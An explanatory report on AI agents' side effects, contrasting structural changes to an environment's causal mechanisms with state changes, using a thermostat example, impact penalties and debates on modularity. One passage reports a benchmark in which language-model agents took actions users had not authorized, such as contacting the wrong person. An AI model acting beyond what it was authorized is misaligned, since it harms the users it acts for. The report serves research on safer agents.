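# Side effects of AI agents: changing an environment's causal structure versus changing its state

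## What is a side effect, and what does it mean to change a causal structure?

In artificial intelligence research, a side effect is a change an agent makes to its environment that its task did not require. An agent is any system that picks actions in pursuit of a goal, such as a robot, a game-playing program, or a language model with access to someone's email. The standard example is a robot that has to carry a box across a room. It takes the shortest path, walks into a vase and breaks it, and still delivers the box on time.

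An agent can disturb its surroundings by changing their current state, as when a robot lets a room go cold, or by changing what influences what, as when a robot cuts the wire between the thermostat and the heater. We need some vocabulary from reinforcement learning and causal modelling to ask whether this difference is real and whether it helps in building agents with fewer side effects.

The word "required" in the definition excludes effects that the task cannot be done without. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, the DeepMind researcher Victoria Krakovna called breaking the vase a side effect because the robot could have crossed the room without doing so. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) compares the vase with the eggs an agent breaks to make an omelette. Breaking the eggs is as irreversible as breaking the vase,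 but it is not a side effect, because the omelette requires it. Irreversibility alone is therefore not enough to make an effect a side effect.

The definition also doesn't determine whether a change is bad. Krakovna's interview includes an example from the researcher Stuart Armstrong, in which an agent knocks a bucket of water into a swimming pool. Perhaps nobody minds if the water was ordinary, but somebody does if it was some special kind, though the physical event is much the same. Krakovna thought it was probably impossible to build a useful measure of side effects without any information about what people want.

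### Why a list of forbidden effects fails

Later work on side effects often refers back to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016), which lists them first among five ways that machine-learning systems might cause accidents. The paper attributes side effects to what the designer leaves out of the reward. If a designer rewards a robot only for moving a box, a vase in its path counts for zero. A robot that maximizes its reward will then, without malice or faulty reasoning, break the vase for even a tiny gain in speed.

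The designer could penalize the robot for breaking the vase, but it might also short out an electrical socket or damage the walls, and the designer would have to think of each of these in advance. The same difficulty shaped *SafeLife 1.0* (2019), a simulated environment for testing agents. There tend to be more side effects than anyone can list, so a fair test must not tell the agent beforehand which ones will count. Amodei and colleagues and Krakovna and colleagues both connect this difficulty with the frame problem, an old puzzle in AI about how to describe an action without listing everything it leaves unchanged.

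The designer wanted to write something like "move the box, and otherwise leave things alone". Amodei and colleagues gave two reasons to look for a general version of the second clause. First, different tasks share many of the same side effects (a painting robot and a cleaning robot should both avoid knocking over furniture), so a solution for one might carry over to another. Second, unplanned changes are likely to be bad on average, because they disturb an environment that people may already have arranged to their liking. The second reason is weaker when the starting state is one that nobody wants to preserve, such as a burning house.

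Newer kinds of agent still have this problem. In *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026), 11 language models each attempted 201 tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. In 15.2% of the 2,211 runs, the agent took an action that the user had not authorized, such as writing to the wrong record or contacting the wrong person. Among runs that achieved the user's goal, the rate was still 12.8%. Ambiguous requests had by far the highest rate, at 38.8%. Tasks that had interdependent items or spanned several tools had about twice the rate of tasks with independent items. The benchmark counts unauthorized actions rather than changes that the task did not require, but the two overlap heavily.

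### Penalizing change

Most of the technical proposals come from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error from a numerical score. At each time step, the environment is in some state, meaning the values that all the modelled variables have at that moment. The agent chooses an action, the environment moves to a new state, and the agent receives a score called the reward. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing an action given the state. The agent learns by looking for a policy that collects as much reward as possible over time, usually with later rewards counting somewhat less than earlier ones. Researchers often add an action that does nothing, which Krakovna and colleagues define as having the same effect as switching the agent off for one step.

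In these terms, the general remedy is to subtract something from the reward whenever the agent changes more than it should:

total reward = task reward − λ × d(s, b)

Here s is the actual state and b is the baseline, the situation it is compared with. The deviation measure d expresses the difference between them as a number, and the weight λ ≥ 0 sets how much that number counts relative to the task. The subtracted quantity is an impact measure, which is meant to grow with the agent's side effects. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, observe that this formula covers most proposals in the literature, and that a designer can examine the baseline, deviation measure and weight separately.

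A designer might take the baseline to be what would have happened had the agent done nothing. The deviation measure can be simple, such as a count of the variables that differ, or less simple, such as a comparison of what the agent could still achieve from each of the two situations. The weight λ is awkward to choose because the deviation measure does not distinguish changes the task needed from other changes, so broken eggs add to d just as a broken vase does. λ must be small enough that the agent still breaks the eggs, but large enough that it avoids breaking the vase.

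Suppose, for example, that each broken object adds 1 to d, that the agent incurs the penalty once, and that walking round the vase reduces its reward by 0.2 because it takes longer. The detour is then worthwhile for any λ above 0.2. Suppose also that an omelette earns a reward of 10 and takes three eggs. It is still worth making as long as 3λ is less than 10, so any λ between 0.2 and about 3.3 gives the right behaviour in both cases. If the omelette earns only 0.5, λ must be below about 0.17 for the agent to make it, so no value of λ will lead the agent both to spare the vase and to make the omelette.

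Even where a good range for λ exists, finding it can be risky. Designers commonly start with a high λ, under which the agent does nothing, and lower it until the agent does something useful. Lindner and colleagues point out that if the steps are a fixed size, the designer may skip the good range, and the agent will go from doing nothing to acting unsafely. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) replaces the fixed weight with one that the system adjusts as it runs, which gives a formal guarantee on how often violations occur but leaves open what d should measure.

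Amodei and colleagues had already recognized that the hard part is defining change. Penalizing change to the environment seems natural, they wrote, but then "we need to formalize 'change to the environment.'" They first considered penalizing the distance between the present state and the initial one, but rejected this because the agent would resist every source of change, including the weather and other people. They then considered comparing the state the agent brings about with the state that would have followed if it had behaved passively, which excludes changes that would have happened anyway. But passivity is hard to define, since a robot that suddenly stops while holding a heavy box is not being passive in any useful sense. They suggested starting instead from a policy known to be safe, if not very good, and improving on it.

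Both attempts also face the difficulty that the distance between two states depends on how someone chose to describe them. For example, a room with a spinning fan is constantly changing if the state records the angle of the blades, but not if it records only that the fan is on.

Amodei and colleagues also considered penalizing an agent's influence, whether or not the agent uses it. For example, a cleaning robot should perhaps not carry a bucket of water into a room full of electronics, even if it never intends to pour. One existing measure of influence is empowerment, roughly the amount of information that an agent's choice of actions can convey about the future state. They explained why this measure would not work in its current form. A button that cuts the power to a million houses counts for only one bit of empowerment, because the agent can only press it or not press it. If a bystander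 writes down everything the agent does, the agent gains a great deal of empowerment but has hardly any impact. An agent trying to reduce its empowerment might also smash a vase now so that it could not smash it later. They presented these ideas as preliminary and proposed only a small first experiment, in which an agent moves a block through a room of vases that nobody has told it to avoid.

The worry has since gone by several names. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) traces it from side-effect avoidance and reversibility in reinforcement learning to tests of language-model agents. In one of these tests, a second language model simulates the real tools so that mistakes do no damage.

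### Variables, arrows and interventions

Both formulas that Amodei and colleagues tried compare one state with another. To describe a cut wire, we also need the vocabulary of causal models. Reinforcement learning usually treats the environment's behaviour as one large rule that maps the whole state and the action to the next state, or to the probabilities of various next states. A causal model breaks this rule into smaller ones, one for each variable.

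The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) uses a gas grill as its example. The variables include the position of the knob (from 0 for off to 3 for high), the gas level, the flame and how well cooked the meat is. Three equations connect them:

- gas level = gas connected × gas knob
- flame = gas level × igniter
- meat cooked = flame × meat on

Each equation has an effect on the left and its causes on the right. A drawing of the model has an arrow from every cause to its effect, so the gas level and the igniter each have an arrow to the flame. An arrow shows that one variable influences another, but only the equation shows how and how strongly. The model also leaves out some conditions, such as the oxygen a flame needs, and the equations hold only because there is normally enough of it.

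A rule of this kind, by which one variable's value depends on others, is a mechanism. The causal structure is the set of all mechanisms, including which variables each one depends on. This definition is broader than the encyclopedia's, which covers only the arrows. The arrows alone are too coarse for studying side effects, because damaging a heater so that it gives half as much heat changes a mechanism but leaves every arrow in place.

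Causal models also define precisely what it means to intervene on a variable, which is to set its value from outside, replacing its equation and leaving all the others unchanged. Suppose the gas is connected, the knob is at 3, the igniter is pressed and the meat is on. The flame is then 3 and the meat comes out well done. Now somebody pours kerosene into the grill and lights it with a match, producing a low flame. In the model, "flame = 1" replaces "flame = gas level × igniter". The meat comes out rare because its equation still holds, and the gas level stays at 3 because effects travel only in the direction of the arrows. On the drawing, the intervention erases the arrows that point into the flame.

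### A room with a thermostat

A smaller system is enough to show both kinds of disturbance. A room has a temperature T, and its thermostat has a setting S, which can be any whole number of degrees from 15 to 25 and is now at 20. The outdoor temperature is O. A wire connects the thermostat to the heater. While the wire is intact, the temperature follows this mechanism from one step to the next:

next T = T + 0.5(S − T)

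At every step the room closes half the gap between its temperature and the setting. The outdoor temperature does not appear, because in this simplified room the heating makes up fully for whatever the weather does. If somebody cuts the wire, a different mechanism takes over:

next T = T + 0.1(O − T)

Now the room drifts towards the outdoor temperature, closing a tenth of the gap at each step. An arrow from O to T has replaced the arrow from S to T. In both cases T also depends on its own previous value. This doesn't create a cycle as long as the temperature at each step is a separate variable, because every arrow then runs forward in time.

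A robot in the room has the task of carrying boxes to a freezer, which doesn't require changing the heating. It can save effort in either of two ways. It can leave the freezer open, which lowers T to 15 once, or it can cut the wire, which runs across its path. (A real freezer left open would eventually warm the room because its motor gives off heat, but the example ignores this.)

Suppose T starts at 20 and it is 10 degrees outside. After the robot leaves the freezer open, the temperature goes from 15 to 17.5, 18.75, and about 19.4, and by the fourth step it is within half a degree of 20. After the robot cuts the wire, the temperature is still 20 at first. It then falls to 19, 18.1, and about 17.3, and keeps falling towards 10.

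Leaving the freezer open is a state change because it alters the value of a variable but leaves every mechanism as it was. Cutting the wire is a structural change, which is a lasting change in a mechanism or in which variables influence which. The open freezer changes the temperature, but the mechanism that controls the temperature then restores it. Cutting the wire doesn't change the temperature at first, but it removes the mechanism that would have corrected this disturbance and every later one, and people in the room can no longer adjust the temperature by turning the dial.

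## How exactly does a structural change differ from a state change?

A causal model consists of variables and equations, and the two kinds of change alter different parts of it. Huber's *Intervening is Conditioning* sets out the usual form, in which a model has a signature and a set of equations. The signature lists the variables and their possible values, and it separates exogenous variables, whose values come from outside the model, from endogenous variables, which each have an equation. In the thermostat room, the setting S and the outdoor temperature O are exogenous, and the room temperature T is endogenous.

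When an agent acts and then stops, it leaves the room in a state x′, with a set of equations F′ governing every later step. Without its action, the state would have been x and the equations F.

- In a state change, x′ differs from x, but F′ is the same as F.
- In a structural change, F′ differs from F, whether or not x′ differs from x.

One act can change both the state and the structure, as when a robot drags an open freezer across the wire and cuts it. Two sets of equations are the same only if they give the same results for every combination of values the variables could take, including combinations that never occur. Two rules can therefore differ even if they agree at every temperature the room ever has.

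### Five kinds of change

The mildest change is a one-off shock to a value, such as the open freezer's effect on the temperature. The shock overrides the temperature equation for one step, and then the ordinary equation applies again. After the robot leaves, only the changed value and its effects remain. In the thermostat room, the heater soon corrects the temperature.

Other mechanisms preserve a shock instead of correcting it. A dial stays where it is until somebody turns it, so if the robot brushes against it and moves it from 20 to 25, the room will settle at 25 and stay there. The broken vase is similar. Let V be 1 while the vase is whole and 0 once it is broken, and let H be 1 at any step when something hits it:

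next V = V × (1 − H)

A single hit sets V to zero permanently, but the equation does not change. Breaking the vase is therefore a permanent state change in this model, which shows that permanence alone does not make a change structural.

The next kind is holding a variable fixed, which is the kind of intervention that produced the kerosene flame in the gas grill. Suppose the robot stands at the freezer for ten steps, adjusting the door to keep the room at exactly 15 degrees. The computer scientist Judea Pearl writes this as do(T = 15). During those steps, turning the dial has no effect on the temperature. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the result of this kind of intervention as a new causal structure. When the robot leaves, the usual equation applies again and the room warms up as it does after a single shock.

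Pearl's operation removes arrows only while the hold lasts, which is why the definition of a structural change requires the change to last. In the model with time steps, a shock is a do-operation on the temperature at one step, and a ten-step hold is a do-operation at ten steps. If the robot built a device that kept the room at 15 degrees and left it running, it would replace the temperature equation at every later step, and the change would be structural.

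An agent can also alter a number in a mechanism. If the robot damages the heater so that it works half as well, the temperature follows a new rule:

next T = T + 0.25(S − T)

The room still settles at whatever temperature the dial is set to, but it recovers more slowly. After an open freezer has cooled it to 15 degrees, it warms to 16.25, then to about 17.2 and 17.9. The robot might instead leave a small cooling unit running that lowers the room's temperature by one degree at every step, which adds "− 1" to the original equation. The dial still works, but the room settles two degrees below the setting, at 18 instead of 20. In both cases, the equation stays changed after the robot leaves. *Causal Discovery from Soft Interventions* calls such alterations "mechanism changes" or "parameter changes" and considers them more realistic in many settings than forcing a variable to a fixed value.

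Eberhardt and Scheines, in *Interventions and Causal Inference*, give formal definitions of both holding a variable fixed and altering its mechanism. Their models are probabilistic, so in place of an equation each variable X has a term P(X | parents(X)), the probability of each value of X given the values of its direct causes. They represent an intervention as an extra variable I, which is either off or on and has an arrow only to X. While I is off, the system runs as usual. Switching it on can do either of two things:

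- A "structural" intervention replaces the term with P(X | I), so that X no longer depends on its usual causes.
- A "parametric" intervention replaces it with P(X | parents(X), I = on), so that X still depends on its usual causes, but in a different way.

They use income as an example. An experimenter could in principle assign people incomes at random, which would cut the link between a person's income and their education or their parents' income. This would be enormously expensive, and assigning anyone an income too small to live on would be unethical. Giving each person an extra $10,000 a year is a parametric intervention, because income still depends on education and parents' income.

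Eberhardt and Scheines use terms that are easy to confuse with the ones used here. Their "structural" intervention is a hold on a variable, which may end with the experiment. Their "parametric" intervention alters a mechanism, so if it is permanent, it is a structural change in the sense used here, even though it removes no arrow from the causal graph. They regard the two as opposite ends of a continuum from harder to softer interventions.

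Removing or adding an arrow is a more drastic change to a mechanism. Cutting the wire removes the arrow from S and also changes how the temperature is determined, because something still has to determine it once S no longer does. If the cut had left the heater stuck on instead of off, the drawing would have lost the same arrow, but the room would be getting hotter. An agent can also add an arrow without removing one. Suppose the robot leaves a plank leaning between the door and the dial, so that anybody who opens the door knocks the dial to 25. The plank stays there after the robot leaves and has no effect until somebody opens the door.

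Changing a number in an equation can have almost the same effect as removing an arrow. If damage to the heater reduced the 0.5 in the original equation to 0.001, the arrow from S to T would still be there, but the room would need nearly 700 steps to close half the gap. If the damage reduced it to 0, the arrow would be gone. The difference wouldn't matter to anyone in the room, which is another reason to count changes in mechanisms and not only changes in arrows.

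Finally, an agent can create or destroy a variable. The robot might install a second heater with its own dial, or crush the existing dial so that it no longer has a setting. This changes the signature of the model, and every equation that used the lost variable has to change too. It also makes it harder to measure the distance between two states, because one list of values is now longer than the other, and someone has to decide what value to give a missing dial. A milder case is a peg that stops the dial at 20. The variable still exists, but its range shrinks from 15–25 to 15–20. This is also a structural change, because turning the dial towards 25 now moves it only to 20.

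### A structural change that no thermometer would show

Suppose it is 0 degrees outside. The table compares the room after the robot leaves the freezer open with the same room after the robot cuts the wire.

| Step | Freezer left open | Wire cut |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15 | 20 |
| 1 | 17.5 | 18 |
| 2 | 18.75 | 16.2 |
| 3 | 19.375 | 14.58 |

For the first two readings, the open freezer seems to disturb the temperature more. By step 2 the room with the cut wire is colder, and it keeps losing a tenth of its remaining warmth at every step. On a cold day, a thermometer can therefore detect the cut, but only after a delay.

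When it is 20 degrees outside, the thermometer reads the same whether or not the wire is cut. The rule for the intact wire adds 0.5(S − T) to the temperature, and the rule for the cut wire adds 0.1(O − T). When S, O and T are all 20, both terms are zero, so the room stays at 20 as long as the weather holds and nobody touches anything. The next table gives the three temperatures that follow if something does change.

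| What happens | Wire intact | Wire cut |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20, 20, 20 | 20, 20, 20 |
| Somebody turns the dial to 25 | 22.5, 23.75, 24.375 | 20, 20, 20 |
| The outdoor temperature drops to 0 and stays there | 20, 20, 20 | 18, 16.2, 14.58 |
| A shock sets the room to 15 once | 17.5, 18.75, 19.375 | 15.5, 15.95, 16.355 |

A structural change can therefore be invisible in every state that actually occurs and show only in how the system responds when someone or something intervenes. If the weather stays mild and nobody wants a warmer room, a record of every temperature, setting and outdoor reading would be the same whether the wire was cut or intact.

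Some interventions would fail to reveal the cut. Suppose an inspector holds the room at 20 degrees with a separate heater and then turns the dial. The temperature doesn't change, but it wouldn't have changed with an intact wire either, because holding T fixed removes the arrow the inspector wants to check. Eberhardt and Scheines give a general version of this problem. If A and B both influence C, an experimenter who fixes C by a structural intervention gets the same pattern of dependence as if neither influenced C. An experiment that intervenes on A would tell the two systems apart. Similarly, the inspector has to turn the dial and leave the temperature free to respond.

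Eberhardt and Scheines also worked out how many experiments it takes to recover all the arrows among N variables. If each experiment can intervene on only one variable, N − 1 experiments are enough, and in the worst case necessary, for either kind of intervention. If each experiment can intervene on several variables, log₂(N) + 1 experiments are enough with structural interventions, and one is enough with parametric interventions, because they break no arrows. For eight variables, that means seven experiments when intervening on one variable at a time, or four structural experiments or one parametric experiment when intervening on several. These results assume no unmeasured common causes, no feedback and no sampling error. Parametric interventions also need larger samples and work less well when there are unmeasured common causes.

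Turning a real dial also may not count as setting S in the model. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* explains that an intervention must be "surgical", meaning that it may change the effect only through the variable the experimenter is testing. Giving patients a drug can fail this condition if the attention itself helps them recover. Similarly, if the inspector's body heat warms the room a little while he turns the dial, he may conclude that the wire is intact when it isn't. *What is causal about causal models and representations?* (Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald, 2025) argues more generally that a causal model yields predictions about the world only once someone has decided which real actions correspond to which interventions. *Decision making, symmetry and structure* (Johnston, Ong and Williamson, 2025) looks for assumptions that would justify treating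 a decision maker's actions as interventions in Pearl's sense.

There may also be causal structure that no proper intervention can reveal. In *Direct Cause*, Eberhardt constructs a causal relation for which no intervention meets the usual standard, and finds that every way of loosening the standard gives up something that made the interventionist approach attractive. The thermostat doesn't have this problem, since anybody can turn the dial. But defining the causal structure of every system as the sum of its responses to interventions would be too strong.

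### Two meanings of "modularity"

So far, the robot has cut the wire and changed the rule for T, while the dial and the weather have gone on as before. Many philosophers think that one part of a system can always, in principle, be changed without changing the others, and they call this property modularity. For example, Woodward (2002), in *What Is a Mechanism?*, requires that the behaviour of one part of a mechanism could in principle change independently of the others. Pearl's do-operation relies on the same idea when it replaces one equation and keeps the rest.

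The philosopher Nancy Cartwright (2001) disagrees. In *Modularity*, she distinguishes two versions of the claim. In the first, which she attributes to Pearl, for every effect there could be another system with the same laws, except that a new law fixes that effect at a chosen value. In the second, every effect already has its own cause, which influences nothing else in the system and can push the effect to any value in its range. In the thermostat room, the freezer is such a cause for the temperature T, because it lowers T without affecting the dial or the weather. Cartwright argues mainly against the second version and considers only deterministic systems with linear equations.

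Cartwright's main example is a toaster. As it heats up, a sensor expands and completes a circuit. A solenoid then attracts a catch, which releases a lever that moves the toast rack. The rack is bolted to the lever, so in a working toaster nothing can move the rack without also moving the lever. The lever causes the rack to move, but the rack has no cause of its own. She adds that if all causal systems were modular, with each effect having a cause of its own, nobody could build a bomb that was impossible to defuse.

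The bolt is part of what makes the object a toaster of this design, and a law connects the lever with the rack only given that design. Cartwright thinks that someone who calls the bolt the missing cause, because the rack wouldn't move without it, confuses the causal laws at work in the toaster with the reason why those are the laws.

Her distinction fits the thermostat well. The setting and the temperature are causes and effects within the working system, while the wire is part of the reason why the setting influences the temperature. A structural change, as defined above, is a change to something like the bolt or the wire. (A model with a variable for the wire would record the cut as a change of value instead.)

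The philosopher Daniel Hausman has defended modularity by arguing that a complete cause includes much more than the factor people usually name. It also includes every helping condition and the absence of everything that might interfere. The movement of the rack and the breaking of the circuit share the lever as a cause, but they are unlikely to share all of these other conditions. Cartwright replies that modularity needs a factor that adds to or subtracts from the effect in a regular way, whereas interfering factors often destroy the connection between cause and effect altogether. She also doubts that the helping conditions vary independently of one another. The bolt is always in place in toasters that meet the design, so it doesn't vary. A real factory will produce some toasters with loose bolts, but the same production problem may have loosened other parts as well.

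Pearl defends modularity by arguing that without it, a question such as "what would have happened if the rack had moved?" has no definite answer. Cartwright accepts that his method gives definite answers, but points out that any method that always returned yes or no would too. A method that works well for modular systems needn't work for other systems.

Hausman and Woodward have also argued that modularity is closely connected to the nature of causation. In *Independence, invariance and the causal Markov condition* (1999), they defend the causal Markov condition, the assumption that lets a model treat each variable as depending only on its direct causes, plus independent chance. They claim that anyone who believes causes can be used to manipulate their effects must accept this condition. After further criticism from Cartwright, they acknowledged gaps in the argument and rebuilt it in *Modularity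 and the Causal Markov Condition* (2004). In a companion paper, *Manipulation and the causal Markov condition* (2004), they added that violations of the condition would also conflict with the common expectation that correlations don't arise spontaneously.

Cartwright (2006), in *From metaphysics to method*, objected that the rebuilt argument is invalid and that its premise is really a different claim, that any relation which passes a certain test is causal. *Comment on Hausman & Woodward on the causal Markov condition* (2006) also finds the argument invalid, partly because it uses interventions that break arrows. According to the comment, stating modularity differently would make the argument valid, but the repaired version is unlikely to offer much new insight.

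The definition of a structural change doesn't depend on modularity, because F′ may differ from F in one equation or in all of them. An agent with a hacksaw can also separate the rack from the lever, even though nothing inside a working toaster can. Predicting the consequences does depend on modularity. The forecast for the room with the cut wire relied on the dial and the weather behaving as before. Cartwright describes a device sealed in a vacuum so that nobody can reach one link in the chain without affecting all the others. If an agent opened that device to adjust one part, a forecast that changed one equation and kept the rest would be wrong.

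Some writers on AI forums use "modularity" for a different property, which is better called loose coupling. Parts of a system are loosely coupled if they hardly affect each other, so that people can deal with them one at a time. A system can have either property without the other. For example, two of Cartwright's toasters in separate kitchens are loosely coupled, but within each one the rack still can't move without the lever.

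For the opposite case, take two rooms, each with its own heater and thermostat, and a door between them. While the door is shut, each room follows the original rule, and the rooms settle at their own settings, say 20 and 16. Now the robot wedges the door open and leaves. Each room's temperature gains an extra term, which for the first room is 0.25(T₂ − T₁), where T₁ and T₂ are the temperatures of the two rooms:

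next T₁ = T₁ + 0.5(S₁ − T₁) + 0.25(T₂ − T₁)

The rooms now settle at 19 and 17. Turning the first dial up by 4 degrees used to warm the first room by 4 and the second not at all, but now it warms them by 3 and 1. An engineer could still cut either thermostat's wire without changing the other room's equation, so the rooms are as modular in the philosophers' sense as before. But they are no longer loosely coupled, and nobody can choose the temperature of one room without taking the other into account.

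## Is the difference in the world or only in the description?

Cutting the wire counted as a structural change because it replaced the room's temperature equation. But the model of the room had no variable for the wire. Suppose we add one, W, which is 1 while the wire is intact and 0 once somebody has cut it. A single equation then covers both cases:

next T = W[T + 0.5(S − T)] + (1 − W)[T + 0.1(O − T)]

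When W is 1, only the rule for the intact wire remains, and when W is 0, only the rule for the cut wire. The wire also needs an equation of its own. Let C be 1 at any step when somebody cuts it:

next W = W × (1 − C)

This equation has the same form as the vase's. In the enlarged model, cutting the wire changes one value from 1 to 0 and leaves every equation unchanged, so it is a permanent state change, like breaking the vase. Yet the room, the robot and the wire are the same in both models, so the objection is that a structural change is only a state change in a variable missing from the smaller model.

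### The rewriting works for any structural change

If a variable has an old rule and a new one, we can add a variable W and cover both with the single rule "if W = 1, use the old rule; if W = 0, use the new one". W can have more values if there are more rules. For the damaged heater, we can replace the number 0.5 with a variable for the heater's strength, which the robot lowers to 0.25. Even a crushed dial can be described this way if "missing" is one of the dial's possible values.

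Statisticians routinely represent interventions as variables in a causal graph. *Decision-theoretic foundations for statistical causality* (2020) adds an indicator for every variable that somebody might intervene on, with an arrow from the indicator to that variable. Eberhardt and Scheines used an on-off variable for the same purpose.

We can also rewrite a state change as a structural change. While the dial stays at 20, the equation for the intact wire simplifies to next T = 0.5T + 10, and we can drop S from the model. If somebody turns the dial to 25, the equation becomes next T = 0.5T + 12.5. A number in the mechanism has changed, so turning the dial is a structural change in this smaller model. We can do the same with any variable that keeps one value for long enough.

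In its strongest form, the objection is that the laws of physics don't change when a robot cuts a wire, so a complete model of the world would contain no structural changes. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025) make a similar argument about learning agents in *Curious Causality-Seeking Agents Learn Meta Causal World*. They argue that a mechanism that seems to change is often a fixed one that the agent observes only partly. For example, pushing a door opens it only if it is unlocked, so an agent that can't see the lock will think the effect of pushing has changed.

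Anyone who wants to predict whether a robot will cut the wire has to give W a probability or an equation, which makes W a variable like the others. For comparing an experiment with ordinary life, it is convenient to treat W as a parameter instead, which selects a probability distribution but has no probability of its own. *A Formal Treatment of Sequential Ignorability* (2013) treats the indicator of which regime is in force this way.

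The choice of labels can change a formal result. *Discovering Agents* (2022) divides variables into object-level variables and mechanism variables, which govern how the object-level ones behave. Its method looks for agents, meaning systems that adapt when the mechanisms around them change. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) argues that the method doesn't define what makes a variable a mechanism. In its example, a model of a mouse and some cheese has the same causal structure with and without mechanism labels, but the method finds an agent only in the labelled version. An impact measure that penalized changes to whatever the designer had labelled "structure" would have the same weakness.

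### Variables that decide what influences what

One reply, from AI forums, is to accept the rewriting. People do break structures. If a single fixed graph described the environment completely, they couldn't, and the structure would need no protection. So something that can change must determine what influences what. The main example is position, because most objects directly influence only the objects near them, and moving an object changes what it can affect. A cook can fetch cocoa powder without thinking about the oven, the bowl or the scales, but only while these are where they should be. On this view, protecting an environment's structure means protecting the variables that determine it. These writers call them "second-order" variables. They are the switch variables of this report, and W is one of them.

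The difference between a cut wire and an open freezer is now a difference between two kinds of variable. *Context-Specific Independence in Bayesian Networks* (2013) supplies a test that makes this precise, which W passes and T fails. An ordinary causal graph leaves out an arrow only if the influence is absent for all values of the other variables. Context-specific independence is weaker, because it only requires the influence to be absent for a particular value of some other variable. When W is 0, the dial has no influence on the temperature, whatever T and O are. When W is 1, the weather has no influence on it. No value of T removes an influence in this way, since raising the dial by one degree adds 0.5 to the next temperature whether the room is at 15 or 25.

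This strict test misses the heater that works at half strength, because the dial still has some influence. A looser test would count any variable that changes how strongly another one matters as a switch, but then the dial would be a switch for the wire. On the 20-degree day, cutting the wire made no difference with the dial at 20, but lowered the next temperature by 2.5 degrees with the dial at 25. Whenever one variable changes the strength of another's influence, the reverse is also true, so we can't use the looser test to decide which of the two is the switch.

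Even the strict test sometimes gives this result. In the gas grill, the flame equals the gas level times the igniter. Neither affects the flame when the other is off, so each is a switch for the other. An empty vase almost qualifies too, because once it is broken, hitting it no longer affects whether it is whole, but this influence is only on the vase itself. If the vase holds flowers, whether it is broken also determines whether water poured into it reaches them.

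### Switches that control other switches

Suppose a locked cover protects the wire, and L is 1 while it is locked. The equation for the wire becomes:

next W = W × (1 − C(1 − L))

The cutters now work only if the cover is unlocked. L determines whether C influences W, and W determines whether S influences T, which makes L a third-order variable. A key could in turn determine whether anybody can turn the lock. A comment under *Synthesizing Standalone World-Models, Part 2*, a 2025 forum post on how a machine could learn a compact model of the world, points out that this recursion can continue indefinitely.

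The regress doesn't interfere with prediction, because a finite model has a finite number of variables, each with one fixed equation, and calculating a variable's next value doesn't require knowing its order. The orders needn't even form a ranking. Suppose the cover has a latch instead of a lock, and the latch fails when the room is below freezing. The temperature then determines whether the cutters can reach the wire, and the wire determines whether the dial influences the temperature, so each variable is above the other in one respect.

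The regress does matter for a rule such as "leave second-order variables alone". A robot that unlocks the cover and leaves it open follows the rule, but a careless robot can then cut the wire. If the rule protects variables of every order, it protects the temperature in the room with the latch, and the distinction no longer excludes any variable.

The forum post reports that switch variables got "very clunky very fast" when used for a related purpose, controlling which part of the world a model focused on. It suggests having a learner infer the structure itself, treated as uncertain, instead of using a fixed list of variables with switches attached. One of its examples is the glider in Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that all follow one unchanging rule. The glider is a small pattern that moves diagonally across the grid, so the cells it consists of keep changing. The structure is fixed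 when described in terms of cells, but in terms of gliders, what can affect what depends on where they are. Physicists have the same choice when they describe a flowing liquid. They can record what happens at fixed points, which always have the same neighbours, or follow parcels of liquid whose neighbours change.

### Causal graphs that depend on the state

Researchers in reinforcement learning already use models in which the causal graph depends on the state. Pitis, Creager and Garg (2020), in *Counterfactual Data Augmentation using Locally Factored Dynamics*, start with a global model whose equations hold at all times. Its graph has an arrow from one variable to another if the first directly influences the second in any situation. In practice, this connects nearly every variable to nearly every other. The two arms of a robot can collide, for example, so each has an arrow to the other, even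 though they are usually too far apart to touch.

Pitis and colleagues then restrict the model to a region of its states, such as those in which the arms are far apart. The equations stay the same, but some inputs no longer make a difference, so their arrows disappear. They call the result a local causal model. In the thermostat room, one region contains all the states with W = 1 and the other contains all those with W = 0, and each has its own graph. Cutting the wire moves the room from one region to the other. Both descriptions are correct because this changes the state of the global model and also changes which local model applies.

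Local structure also has practical uses. Suppose a robot has recorded ten movements with its arms far apart. The left arm's part of any recording can be paired with the right arm's part of any recording, which gives 100 combinations. In general, n recordings with m independent parts give nᵐ combinations. Those that bring the arms within reach of each other must be discarded, because the real arms might have collided. Agents that trained on the extra data learned from fewer real movements. This counts against the idea that local structure is only a way of describing the world. The designers chose to describe the world in terms of arms, but that choice didn't determine whether the arms touched, and mixing recordings in which they had touched would have produced false data.

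Later systems make the dependence on the state more explicit. *CAIMAN* (2025), a method for training robots that move about and handle objects, measures how far a robot's actions can influence each object from its current state. The robot can influence an object only when it is close enough, so training rewards it for getting close. *WhatIf* (2026) computes a new causal graph at every step, including the strength of each arrow, from the physical state (which includes properties such as mass and friction), the recorded history and the robot's action. The causal structure in *WhatIf* is the output of a fixed function, as the objection predicts.

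Zhao and colleagues give their agent several causal graphs and a rule that selects one according to the state. Two graphs count as different only if at least one arrow differs, so a heater at half strength wouldn't need a new graph. In a simulated test with states unlike those in training, their model's predictions were right about 63% of the time, compared with 58% for the best rival method and 31% for an ordinary neural network. The lead over the rival is small compared with the variation between runs, which was 10 points or more for both. Even a clear lead would show only that selecting a graph by state is useful, which is compatible with the objection.

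*Systems with Switching Causal Relations* (Willig, Tobiasch and colleagues, 2024) gives examples both of a selected structure that controls the system and of one that only labels what the system is doing. In the first, agent A follows agent B, so B's position influences A's. A's policy controls this causal link, which would disappear if A adopted a policy of standing still. The second is a simple model of stress, in which stress dies away below about the middle of the scale and reinforces itself above it. The same equations produce both modes, and the only way to change the mode is to change the stress level. Willig and colleagues therefore conclude that the mode is a descriptive label, though they have no general test for telling the two cases apart.

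The wire is like the policy in that someone can cut or reconnect it without changing the dial or the room's current temperature. A label that read "warming" whenever the room was colder than the setting would be different, because nobody could change it without changing the temperature or the dial. So some switches are more than names for patterns in the other variables.

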